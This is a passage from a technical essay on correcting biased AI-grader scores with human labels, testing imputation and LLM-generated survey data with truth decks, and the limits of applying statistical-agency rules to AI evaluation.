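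Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its modern name and extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They use the term "the imputation approach" for treating a model's predictions as real measurements. Their formula for an average is the difference estimator from survey sampling, as they note. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman and argues that machine learning researchers have largely overlooked fifty years of survey research on it. Official statisticians still build on the formula. For example, *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) starts from it and adds predictions fitted to the survey's own sample.

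A later version, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023), adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader counts:

human average + λ × (grader's average on the 10,000 − grader's average on the 500)

Suppose people pass 72 percent of the 500 answers and the grader passes 77.5 percent of them. Since the grader passed only 75.5 percent of the 10,000, the 500 were probably slightly better than average. With the weight λ at 1, the developer subtracts the full 2-point difference from 72 and gets 70. With λ at 0, the developer ignores the grader and gets 72. The best weight depends on how closely the grades follow the human labels. For A it is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 70.6 and cuts the margin of error to about 3.0 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take 1.84 times as many of them, compared with 1.6 times for the unweighted formula. The weight also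 matters for poor graders, because the unweighted formula can be less precise than using the human labels alone. Mozer points out that survey statisticians already had the weighted version too, as the generalized regression estimator.

A developer comparing two models has to correct each one separately. The grader gave A 75.5 and B 69.5, though both are right 70 percent of the time, so A's score is 5.5 points too high and B's is half a point too low. If the developer pools equal samples of both models' answers, the average excess is 2.5 points. Subtracting that from each score gives A 73 and B 67, which leaves the false gap at 6 points. Mozer shows that collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error. Separate corrections put both models at 70, but with 500 human labels for each, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, which is too wide to detect a real gap of 2 or 3 points.

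### Correcting from the grader's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour an older correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. It uses the grader's sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of right answers it passes, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of wrong answers it fails. If p is the grader's pass rate,

corrected score = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

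For A, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.70, so the corrected score is 0.455 ÷ 0.65, or 70 percent.

With the same 500 human labels, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of 4.4 points, worse than the 4.0 points from human labels alone. Only 150 of the 500 answers are wrong, so the estimate of q₀ is imprecise, and dividing by 0.65 increases every error by about half. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the mix of right and wrong answers to shorten the interval, but for A even the best mix gives a margin of about 4.1 points.

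Unlike the difference estimator, this correction doesn't require the labelled answers to contain the same share of right answers as the test. Suppose the developer reuses an old labelled set in which half the answers are right. The grader passes 62.5 percent of them, 12.5 points too many. The difference estimator would subtract those 12.5 points from A's 75.5 and give 63, which is 7 points too low. The correction from error rates still gives 70.

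But this works only if the grader's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both sets. If the old set came from B, whose wrong answers the grader fails 90 percent of the time, A's corrected score would be 0.655 ÷ 0.85, or 77 percent, which is further from the truth than the raw score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises developers to justify sharing a labelled set between models. It suggests estimating q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model and checking whether the difference between the models is clearly above or below zero.

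Lee and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used a tenth of the votes to correct a GPT-4.1-mini grader, and the bias fell for all six models. The 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate at least 95 percent of the time, but they were wide, roughly plus or minus 9 to 13 points. None of the seven graders they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for this correction to beat the human votes alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers has to be correct more than 85 percent of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right.

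### How many human labels can a grader save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out the most that any correction of this kind can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's verdicts on one model's answers. However many answers the grader scores, the human labels can count for at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

times their number. For A, ρ² is 0.48, so the limit is 1.92.

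Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and the limit can't exceed 2, if the grader agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. This is usually the case when a developer tests a new model that is better than the available graders. Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time and the grader agrees with people on 90 percent of its answers. If the grader catches every wrong answer, it must also fail an equal number of right ones, so half the answers it fails are right. The human labels then count for only 1.8 times their number.

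The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, human labels on a uniform random sample, and an unbiased correction that uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. Model A doesn't meet the condition, because its grader agrees with people on 87.5 percent of answers while A is right on only 70 percent, but its limit is still below 2. Dorner and colleagues found the same in most of their tests, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

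High agreement with people is weak evidence that a grader is useful. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a grader that passes every answer agrees with people 90 percent of the time and adds no information. Dorner and colleagues also show that a grader with 90 percent agreement can overstate or understate a model's accuracy by up to 10 points. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, a grader would need at least 99 percent agreement on both.

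Developers can do better by using the grader's stated probability that an answer is right, which was more useful than a plain pass or fail in Dorner and colleagues' tests. The limit also rises when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is 4, although A's case shows the actual gain can be much smaller.

Another option is to collect more human labels where the grader is least reliable, as survey samplers have done since the 1930s. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) recommends this for model graders. Suppose half the answers are maths solutions, where the difference between the human and grader scores has a variance of 0.04, and half are essays, where the variance is 0.20. The best split of 500 labels is about 155 for maths and 345 for essays. An even split would need about 15 percent more labels to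 give an equally precise estimate.

A model grader sometimes adds nothing to the human labels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model graders with workers who had rated AI output for tasks in their own occupations. The best grader explained 8.5 percent of the variation in individual workers' ratings. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, that could make the human labels worth at most about 1.09 times their number. In practice, the median gain was zero, and the intervals were wider than those from human labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could easily remove the graders' average bias, but a constant set without using the graders' ratings worked equally well.

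In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. A's grader meets the 0.4 threshold.

### What happens without a correction

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies. They then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The conclusions were wrong in about 31 percent of cases for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest.

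With GPT-4o's labels, the analysis found a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where the human labels showed none. It missed 32 percent of the real differences and reversed the direction of another 4 percent. In one task, even some labels that scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

These figures may overstate the problem today. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it changed from significant to not significant, so a tiny labelling error could make a borderline result count as wrong, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. The models tested are also old. Better ones would probably make fewer mistakes, though the gains from larger size had begun to level off among those tested.

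The study also tested remedies. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase probably comes from having few human labels. The correction widens the error bars to a realistic size, so small effects are no longer detectable.

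Few researchers take these precautions. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested model labelling or gave advice on it. Of the 85 that recommended it, 48 ignored the need to validate the model. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16 percent of more than 400 AI benchmark papers report any statistics. Researchers who check a grader typically report how well it agrees with people and then analyse its raw scores, a practice that Arawjo and Jane Paik Kim criticise. For several common measures of agreement, Arawjo's simulations showed the highest risk of false positives when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random error.

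Arawjo notes that proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and some way of reducing grader error, but don't give methods for small tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives more specific advice. It recommends reporting whether each evaluation's score is raw or corrected, how many answers people labelled, and which sources of randomness the confidence interval covers.

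### What breaks the correction

The labelled answers have to be a random sample. A developer looking for unfair rejections, for example, might ask people to check only the answers that A's grader failed. People pass 3.5 of every 24.5 of these, or 14 percent, so the average gap between the human and grader labels is +14 points. Adding that to the grader's pass rate of 75.5 percent gives almost 90, which is much worse than no correction.

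A sample can include some kinds of answer at a higher rate than others if the developer knows each answer's chance of selection and weights it accordingly. For example, if people label one in ten failed answers and one in fifty passed answers, each passed answer in the sample has to count five times as much as a failed one. Weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of selection.

The developer also shouldn't use the same human labels to improve the grader and to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method's guarantee holds only if the predictions are made independently of the labelled data. If someone rewrites the grader's instructions until they work well on the 500 answers, the gap on those answers will be smaller than on the other 10,000. The developer can split the sample and use one part for each purpose, but Arawjo finds that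 evaluation tools rarely separate the two.

Graders can also change over time. Mozer warns that companies often update their models without notice. Suppose the grader scored the 500 answers in May, but a new version scores the 10,000 in September and accepts 40 percent of A's wrong answers. The raw score is now 78.5, and subtracting the old gap of 5.5 gives 73, which is 3 points too high. If the developer keeps the 500 answers and their human labels, it only has to run the new grader on those answers to measure the new gap. If A itself has changed, people need to label new answers.

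Finally, the correction treats people's labels as the truth. If raters pass 10 percent of A's wrong answers and never fail a right one, the corrected score will be close to 73 instead of the true 70, however many labels the developer collects. This matters more when the model they are grading answers the questions better than the raters could. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for known human error rates, provided that people and the grader make their mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful when a wrong answer is persuasive enough that both pass it.

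Some labels used as the truth come from models. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, experts scored 15 of the 54 sets of code in one test, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. A developer who used all 54 to correct a grader would mostly be measuring how far the grader differs from another model.

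## How do you test whether generated data are good enough?

An agency can't tell whether Eli's imputed wage is right without finding out what Eli earns, but it can test its imputation method on a truth deck, a set of records for people whose wages it knows. The Census Bureau mentions truth decks in its imputation standard as an example of how staff can evaluate imputed values, but doesn't require them.

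### How a truth deck works

1. Choose records without gaps.
2. Calculate the estimates that readers will use, such as the average wage or the gap between two groups.
3. Hide some of the values in the pattern in which real ones go missing.
4. Impute them from whatever is left.
5. Compare the imputed values with the hidden ones, and the new estimates with those from step 2.
6. Repeat with other hidden values, because one selection may be lucky.

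Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a survey has wages for 100 cooks, who average $20 an hour, and 100 electricians, who average $34. A crude method fills every gap with the average of the remaining wages. If the tester hides 10 typical wages from each trade, the hidden and imputed wages both average $27, so the method looks unbiased. But suppose 18 of every 20 people who skip the question in the real survey are electricians. If the tester hides 20 typical wages in that proportion, the hidden ones average $32.60 and the imputed ones $26.38, which is more than $6 too low.

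Hiding values at random is simpler, and textbook examples often start there. The program van Buuren uses to teach the procedure in *How to evaluate imputation methods* deletes about half the values completely at random. Testers often can't be sure why values go missing, so a more realistic test tries several patterns. In a simulation study for NCES, Hu, Salvucci and Cohen (2000) compared 11 imputation methods on six criteria under five kinds of missingness.

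Complete records can also be scarce. Knutson and Martin describe how staff compared four ways to impute missing product data in the US Economic Census. The staff filled the gaps in a sample with each method to create complete artificial populations. They then deleted values from each population 50 times and used every method to fill the new gaps. A method presumably has an advantage in the population it helped create, so building one from each method was fairer than relying on a single population.

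Another option is to look for the missing answers in a different source, as Bollinger and colleagues did with tax records. Aughinbaugh, Groen and Rothstein linked people in the American Community Survey to their answers in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which covers many of the same topics. The gaps in such a test are real, but the outside answers may contain mistakes. Totty and Watson (2024), in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation and Total Survey Error*, warn that when researchers judge altered data against an original survey that has errors, a difference between the two isn't necessarily a loss of accuracy.

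### Three kinds of accuracy

EUREDIT, a research project funded by the European Union, compared new imputation methods, including neural networks, with the standard ones. It tested the methods on six shared data sets, according to Chambers (2003) in *New Approaches to Editing and Imputation*. EUREDIT's *Scientific and Technical Approach* called for evaluating every method with the same procedures. The project had separate criteria for the accuracy of single values, distributions and final estimates.

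A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a tester hides the wages of four electricians, then imputes them with two methods. One gives each electrician the average wage. The other copies wages from randomly chosen donors, and the copied wages happen to be the same four amounts in a different order.

| Years of experience | Hidden wage | Average for everyone | Random donors |
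|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $26 | $34 | $30 |
| 4 | $30 | $34 | $42 |
| 8 | $38 | $34 | $26 |
| 10 | $42 | $34 | $38 |

The average estimates individual wages more accurately, with an error of $6 per person compared with $8 for the donor values. But it gets the distribution wrong because it gives everyone the same wage, while the donor values reproduce the distribution exactly.

The accuracy of the final estimates depends on the question. Both methods get the average wage right, but neither is useful for studying experience. Each year of experience actually adds $2 an hour to wages, but it adds nothing in either imputed column. A regression on experience with some random error added could do reasonably well on all three criteria.

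Always guessing the mean predicts single values better than random draws do, even when the draws come from exactly the right distribution, because the draws have, on average, twice the squared error. A tester who looks only at that error will therefore prefer data in which everyone has the same value.

Always giving the most common answer to a survey question is the equivalent of guessing the average. This may explain some impressive results for language models that stand in for respondents. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) gave models the profiles of 1,482 people from a Chilean survey and had the models answer 16 of its questions in their place. The researchers describe the results on trust as excellent. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each matched 94.0 percent of people's answers on trust in political parties.

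They also report two other common measures of how well predicted answers match real ones, precision and the F1-score, which were 0.883 and 0.911 for all three models. Suppose 94 percent of people chose the same answer and a model gave that answer to everyone. Averaged over the possible answers in proportion to how many people chose each, its scores would be

precision = 0.94² = 0.884

F1 = 2 × 0.94² ÷ (1 + 0.94) = 0.911.

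The match is so close that the models probably gave nearly everyone the same answer. If so, Chileans who do trust political parties would be missing from the artificial sample. On a question about the state of the economy, 13 models matched only 44 to 55 percent of the answers.

### Language models as survey imputers

Predicting one missing answer from a person's other answers should be easier than simulating the whole person. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) used language models to impute more than 5 million answers from four surveys in the US and Germany, and evaluated the results with measures that statisticians apply to multiple imputation.

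Most of the data came from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's panel of US adults. For each of 140 opinion questions, the researchers took 500 people, hid half of their answers, and imputed them from 12 personal details such as age, religion and political ideology. They then estimated how strongly the answers related to ideology and compared the result with the relationship among everyone who had answered the question.

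The researchers hid the answers in five ways. One was completely at random. In two others, answers were more likely to be missing for people at one end of the ideological scale, and in the last two, for people whose answers were at one end of the answer scale.

The researchers tested six open-weight language models with up to 120 billion parameters. They first compared 84 ways to prompt two of these models on a separate set of questions, and chose one that resembles a hot deck. The prompt shows the model the most similar people who answered the question, the model gives a probability for each possible answer, and software draws the imputed answer from those probabilities.

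The standard methods included predictive mean matching, which uses a regression to find donors with similar predicted answers, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data. The table shows how often the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true relationship, which should be 95 percent of the time. The median error of the estimated relationship is in brackets.

| Method | Hidden at random | Hidden by ideology | Hidden by the answer itself |
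|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean matching | 96% (0.038) | 95% (0.047) | 88% (0.052) |
| TabPFN | 94% (0.039) | 89% (0.041) | 86% (0.047) |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples | 91% (0.035) | 88% (0.044) | 88% (0.048) |
| gpt-oss-120b without examples | 76% (0.045) | 65% (0.064) | 78% (0.049) |
| Commonest answer among similar people | 86% (0.043) | 51% (0.089) | 80% (0.055) |
| Dropping people with hidden answers | 96% (0.040) | 91% (0.046) | 89% (0.062) |

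The best language model's errors were about as small as those of the standard methods, but its intervals missed the true value more often than those of predictive mean matching. The model did much worse when it was given no examples, which is how researchers usually simulate respondents. Hiding answers at random is a poor test, as the results for the method that copied the most common answer among similar people show. Its intervals contained the true value 86 percent of the time when the gaps were random, but only 51 percent when they depended on ideology.

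Dropping the incomplete records worked almost as well as the best imputation, so imputation could add fairly little on this task. The language model was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on specialised chips to impute one question, while the standard methods took 1 to 7 seconds, mostly on a laptop.

The results also depended on the topic. Predictive mean matching's average success rate across the questions in a survey never fell below 86 percent in any of the 14 Pew surveys. The lowest survey average was 76 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 50 percent for a smaller Qwen model, and these models' worst results were on race and on gender and leadership.

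Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test 100 times with the Qwen model on two questions. When they hid answers at random to a question about whether ambition helps a woman become a top executive, only 19 percent of the model's intervals contained the true value, compared with 93 percent for predictive mean matching. On a question about how often people see doctored videos, 96 percent of the model's intervals did. A good result on one topic is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on another.

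### Why accuracy picks the wrong method

Studies of simulated respondents usually report how many answers a model gets right or how closely the overall distribution of its answers matches people's. Holtdirk and colleagues checked whether these measures would have picked the methods that gave the best estimates. They ranked the 84 ways to prompt the Qwen model by accuracy and F1-score, and compared these rankings with rankings based on the error of the estimated relationship and how often the intervals contained the true value. The highest correlation they found was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order.

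The comparison between methods gave a similar result. A method based on decision trees had the highest or nearly the highest F1-score under every pattern of missing data, but its intervals contained the true value only 73 to 85 percent of the time. As in the wage example, a method does better on these scores by filling in the likeliest answer, even when the data should include some unlikely ones.

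Comparing whole distributions worked better when the gaps depended on ideology. It ranked the methods in almost the same order as the error of the final estimate did, with a correlation of 0.90. When the gaps depended on the answer itself, the correlation was only 0.08. The remaining answers were then unrepresentative, and methods that learned from them reproduced the distortion. Language models given no examples avoided this and matched the true distribution best, but they were poor at predicting who would give which answer.

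These measures aren't always misleading. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy ranked the prompts about as well as the noise in the data allowed. But a developer can't know in advance whether a measure will work this well, so it's safer to directly test the estimate that matters.

The study's results warrant some caution. It tested one kind of relationship, with gaps in one question at a time, and the researchers deliberately chose questions where gaps that depend on the missing answer do the most damage. Larger models might also do better.

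### When the imputer has seen the answers

Larger models did beat the standard methods in another comparison. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and six other methods on 20 real data sets and nine artificial ones, with 5, 10 or 20 percent of the values hidden. The table shows the typical error as a share of each variable's range, averaged over the three rates. MICE uses regressions and missForest uses decision trees.

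| Method | Real data, hidden at random | Real data, hidden by another variable | Artificial data, hidden at random | Artificial data, hidden by another variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.239 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.257 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.224 |

The language models did better than the other methods on the real data but worse on the artificial data. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, the language models again did better on the real data, but all four methods performed about equally on the artificial data.

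A truth deck is not a valid test if the imputer has already had access to the hidden values, which is a serious possibility here. The researchers chose the real data sets by asking Gemini to suggest some, because its suggestions were likely to be in its training data. The list includes famous teaching examples such as the iris flower measurements.

But general knowledge could also explain the result. A model may have learned that blood pressure tends to rise with age, which would help with a new medical survey too. Tests on the artificial data can't separate the two explanations, because neither memory nor general knowledge could help with columns that have no real-world meaning and that the models had never seen. Memory also doesn't guarantee better results. The standard methods did better in every test on two other public data sets, on breast cancer in Wisconsin and on hepatitis.

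A better test would use real data published after the model's training. Holtdirk and colleagues did this with a US health survey from 2024. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the standard methods, and its intervals contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time. It did worse on German election surveys from both before and after its training, so these results don't clearly show that seeing the data in training helped. Mangussi and colleagues' comparison is also limited because it measures only the error of single values, not whether the distributions or relationships in the data were preserved.

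Information can also leak from one part of a data set to another. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, used a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton. They set aside 189 people for testing and hid their answers in four patterns. The hardest pattern imitated a disaster that displaces the most vulnerable people. It hid the answers to all eight questions about hurricane preparation for anyone who met at least two of four conditions: low income, minority background, renting, or a health problem.

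In that test, the researchers' best setup for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a typical error of 1.44 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.50 for missForest and 1.67 for MICE. In the other three tests, missForest had the smallest error. But the prompt in Claude's best setup included how much vulnerable people's answers differed from everyone else's in the other 757 records, where no answers had been hidden. After a real disaster, many of those answers would be missing too.

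The win is also narrow. Only 72 of the people tested were vulnerable, and the researchers didn't calculate a margin of error for the difference between methods. One table also lists the winning setup's average error in the hardest test as −0.121, while another lists it as +0.298.

An average error of zero can hide large errors in both directions. In a test where low-income and minority respondents had more missing answers, the model's average error was zero when its prompt included five random people's answers. But its imputed answers were 0.34 points too high for less vulnerable people and 0.41 points too low for vulnerable ones. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting errors separately for such groups.

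### Synthetic records and a check on the real ones

Agencies can also check individual results that researchers get from generated data, using a method that comes from work on confidentiality. An agency can't publish people's tax records, but it can fit a model to them and publish artificial records drawn from that model. Researchers develop an analysis on the artificial records, and the agency reruns it on the real ones.

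The Census Bureau has done this with the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which combines answers from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) with tax and benefit records. According to its *Synthetic SIPP Data*, the Bureau replaces the actual values with random draws from a model and repeats this to produce four artificial files. This is essentially multiple imputation with every value treated as missing.

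Approved researchers download the files and write their programs. Once a program runs without errors, they can ask the Bureau to run it on the confidential data. Before releasing the results, staff check that they don't reveal anything about individuals. The service is free, and the Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the artificial files without first running their programs on the confidential data this way.

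Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, two Census Bureau economists who had worked on the checks, ran many typical analyses on both versions. For descriptive figures such as averages and medians, the median error was 8 percent. For regressions and other models it was 24 percent, or 12 percent without one study of disability insurance. They also compared the conclusions a researcher would draw from each estimated coefficient:

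| Result on the artificial data | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|
| Same conclusion as on the confidential data | 63% |
| Missed a significant relationship | 33% |
| Found a relationship the confidential data didn't support | 2% |
| Found a significant relationship in the opposite direction | 2% |

The artificial data therefore rarely led to false discoveries but often hid real effects, partly because the confidence intervals were about twice as wide, to allow for the uncertainty that modelling adds. Even these wider intervals contained the original estimate only 35 percent of the time, so the artificial data were also biased.

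Results were worst when researchers added outside data that the Bureau's model hadn't included, or studied how a person's earnings changed over time. This is the congeniality problem again, since the model was built mainly around earnings levels, not year-to-year changes. Ruggles, a critic of synthetic microdata, similarly cites research in which the methods failed to preserve some relationships involving health insurance.

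Rerunning the analysis on the real data corrects a false discovery before publication, but it can't help a researcher who sees no effect in the artificial data and gives up. The artificial data missed many real effects, so overlooking a real effect may be the bigger risk.

The service still existed in July 2025, but the data were ageing. The current version dates from 2018, its latest survey panel began in 2008, and its tax records end in 2014. According to an older notice from the U.S. Census Bureau, researchers could once work on a server at Cornell University. Under a process introduced in 2024, they download the files through links that expire after 48 hours, and the Bureau handles uploads twice a month. A simple check can take as little as seven working days.

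Stanley and Totty think the approach would be hard to expand in its current form. Staff reviewed and ran the programs by hand, and the programs often broke because of missing files or different software versions. Some of this work could be automated.

### An AI test with a sealed human part

A developer could build an AI test the same way. Suppose it wants to measure how well models answer tax questions. A model generates 5,000 questions, which the developer uses to write the grading instructions, fix the software and choose which models to compare. Accountants separately write 500 questions and answers, which the developer's staff don't see. When the test is ready, someone outside the team runs it on the accountants' questions, and only those results count as the official score.

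Suppose model A beats model B by 78 to 70 percent on the generated questions but only by 71 to 70 on the accountants' questions. If the two scores' errors are independent, the 1-point lead has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the models may be equally good and a true 8-point lead looks unlikely. A's advantage on the generated questions may come from the model that wrote them.

The accountants' questions have to cover the situations in which people will use the model. If most users ask about unusual cases but the accountants write mostly routine questions, the test has the same weakness as a truth deck with values hidden at random. The developer should also use the accountants' questions to rerun some comparisons that showed no difference on the generated questions. Otherwise, it could miss real differences, just as researchers using the synthetic SIPP data might never check the effects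 they missed.

The developer also has to limit how often it uses the sealed questions. If it tries 20 equally good versions of a model on them and publishes the best score, luck alone could raise that score by up to about 4 points. After publication, the questions may end up in the training data of later models, so the accountants would need to write new ones for the next test.

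## Where does the comparison with statistical agencies fail?

An agency imputes Eli's wage to learn what workers earn. An AI developer may generate data for a different purpose, have better ways to check the data, and have more to gain from the result. These differences make some of the agencies' rules a poor guide for AI. A few of the rules don't work very well for the agencies either.

### Training aims at ability, not description

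An agency that surveys too many electricians gets the average wage wrong unless it corrects for this. A developer who trains a model to diagnose electrical faults may want far too many examples of some faults. If one fault in 1,000 is dangerous, a representative set of 10,000 examples contains about ten such cases, and the developer might reasonably generate 1,000 more. Survey designers also oversample small groups, but they weight the answers down again afterwards. The developer has less reason to, because it wants the model to recognise the dangerous fault, not to estimate how common it is. (It should still check that the model doesn't start to see that fault everywhere.)

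This objection is right about most training data, but it doesn't cover preference labels, which are meant to represent what people prefer. If those labels are wrong, the model learns to satisfy preferences that people don't have.

The objection also fails for evaluation, because a test score describes how well a model does on some population of tasks. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of routine questions and 50 percent of unusual ones. It scores 82 percent on a test in which 80 percent of the questions are routine. If only 40 percent of users' questions are routine, its accuracy on their questions is 66 percent.

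METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do all the intellectual work that takes a person two hours. The test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

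*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons of this kind with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the benchmark figures from a separate index of capability, but even a much smaller gap would mislead someone who used a benchmark to predict performance at work.

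Some tests have a different aim, such as finding out whether a model can ever help with a cyberattack. The tester should then try the requests most likely to succeed, because one success answers the question. The success rate in such a test is a poor guide to what ordinary users would get.

### A check can add an observation

An imputed wage adds nothing to what the agency knows about Eli, but a verifier adds information that a model's output lacks. The agency would have a verifier if the tax office could tell it whether each imputed wage was right.

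How much a check adds depends on how predictable its result is. If the model solves a share p of the problems, an error-free check adds on average

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information per problem, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That is a full bit if the model solves half of the problems, but only 0.08 bits if it solves 99 percent of them. A million verified answers to easy problems therefore add much less than the number suggests.

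For mathematics and code the objection is strong, as the earlier experiments and examples with verifiers suggest. Elsewhere, most checks cover only part of what the developer cares about:

| Output | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended question |
| Program | Tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
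| Forecast | The event itself | Whether the model reasoned well or was lucky |
| Summary with quotations | Search for the exact words | Whether the quotations support the conclusion |
| Medical advice | The patient's recovery | Whether the advice caused it |
| Philosophical essay | Readers' judgment | Almost everything |

AI progress seems to have sped up most where answers are easy to check. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, finds acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Developers also deliberately targeted both fields, so easy checking may not be the whole explanation.

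METR has tried models on work that is harder to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which matters here because a developer might hope to use a model's scores where no verifier exists.

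It therefore makes sense to relax the agencies' rules only for generated data that has passed particular checks. For example, a proof that passed a proof checker is close to an observation, but medical advice reviewed only by models is still unverified, however many reviewed it.

### Sometimes the model is right and the person is wrong

Agencies normally prefer a reported value to an imputed one, and a developer who corrects a grader with a human-labelled sample similarly prefers people's grades. That second preference becomes doubtful when models are better than people at the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

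Suppose people misjudge 10 percent of programs, a model grader misjudges 3 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two disagree on 12.4 percent of the programs, and the model is right in 78 percent of those cases. A developer who treats the human grades as correct would estimate the model's error rate at 12.4 percent instead of 3 percent.

Agencies don't always prefer the reported value either. According to the National Academies panel, the Census Bureau's annual survey of manufacturers automatically replaced some firms' reported payroll when it differed greatly from administrative records. The Bureau's Standard C2 provides for outside data equivalent in quality to reported data, which could also permit such replacements in business surveys, but the standard sets no criteria.

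Equivalent-quality status matters because data that have it count as reported. The panel describes the total quantity response rate, which is the share of an estimated total that firms reported or that came from another source of equivalent quality, such as a company's annual report. Suppose three firms have sales of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. The first answered the survey, the agency took the second's sales from its annual report, and it imputed the third's. The rate is 80 percent. If the annual report didn't count, the rate would be 50 percent, below the Bureau's 70 percent threshold for a key item.

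Read literally, this definition rules out model labels, because it excludes anything imputed. That makes sense for sales, since an annual report records what the firm sold and an imputation model has no access to the firm's accounts. Grading can be different, because a person who marks a program as correct has to work that out from the program, and a model grader has the same program to work from. But if the question is whether people like an answer, only people can supply the observation. A model's prediction of their preference is still an imputation, even if it is usually right.

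For questions of fact, a developer could reasonably claim that a model's grades are equivalent in quality to those of its usual raters. To support that claim, it would need to compare both sets of grades, on the same random sample, with a standard more reliable than either, such as a verifier or a group of experts with plenty of time. The experts should not know which grades came from the model.

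The developer would also decide beforehand how far the model's error rate may exceed people's. Suppose this limit is 2 percentage points, and the model and people each misjudge 5 percent of answers, independently of each other. The developer then needs about 1,470 answers to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the model is within the limit.

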